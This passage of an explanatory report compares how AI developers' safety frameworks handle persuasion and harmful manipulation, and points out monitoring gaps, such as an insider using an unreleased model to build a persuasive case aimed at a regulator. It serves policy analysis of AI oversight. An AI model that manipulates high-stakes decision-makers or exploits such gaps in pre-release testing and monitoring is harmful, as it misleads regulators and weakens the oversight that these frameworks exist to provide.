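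The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) no longer covers persuasion. OpenAI explained that it already prohibited the use of its products to manipulate political views, that it monitored misuse, and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It also said that persuasion didn't meet the framework's criteria, which cover harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), saw a shift away from treating persuasion as a core risk. Mowshowitz objected that the need for a response from society doesn't excuse OpenAI from doing its part.

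OpenAI's exclusion is easier to defend for the takeover than for some other cases with a single target. A bad purchase can ruin a company without causing damage on that scale, but a regulator who approves a dangerous AI system could cause it. The framework also requires that the harm be impossible with the tools available in 2021. Skilled lobbyists persuaded regulators before then, so OpenAI could argue that AI only makes such persuasion cheaper.

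Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its safety framework. OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, including the European code of practice. The framework lists harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It also sets a lower threshold for severe harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, which a disastrous takeover could exceed.

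The document defines three levels of capability for each of the other dangers but none for manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It says monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, whereas the European code specifically mentions high-stakes decision-makers. Monitoring is also better suited to campaigns, which leave a pattern of similar posts, than to a single memo.

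Monitoring after release can't catch an insider who uses a model before release. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only in some cases, and only for risks that come from getting around oversight. It apparently wouldn't cover an employee who asked an unreleased model to prepare a case for a particular regulator. The older *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach, applies to some systems that only staff can use, but it requires testing them only for the dangers it tracks, which no longer include persuasion.
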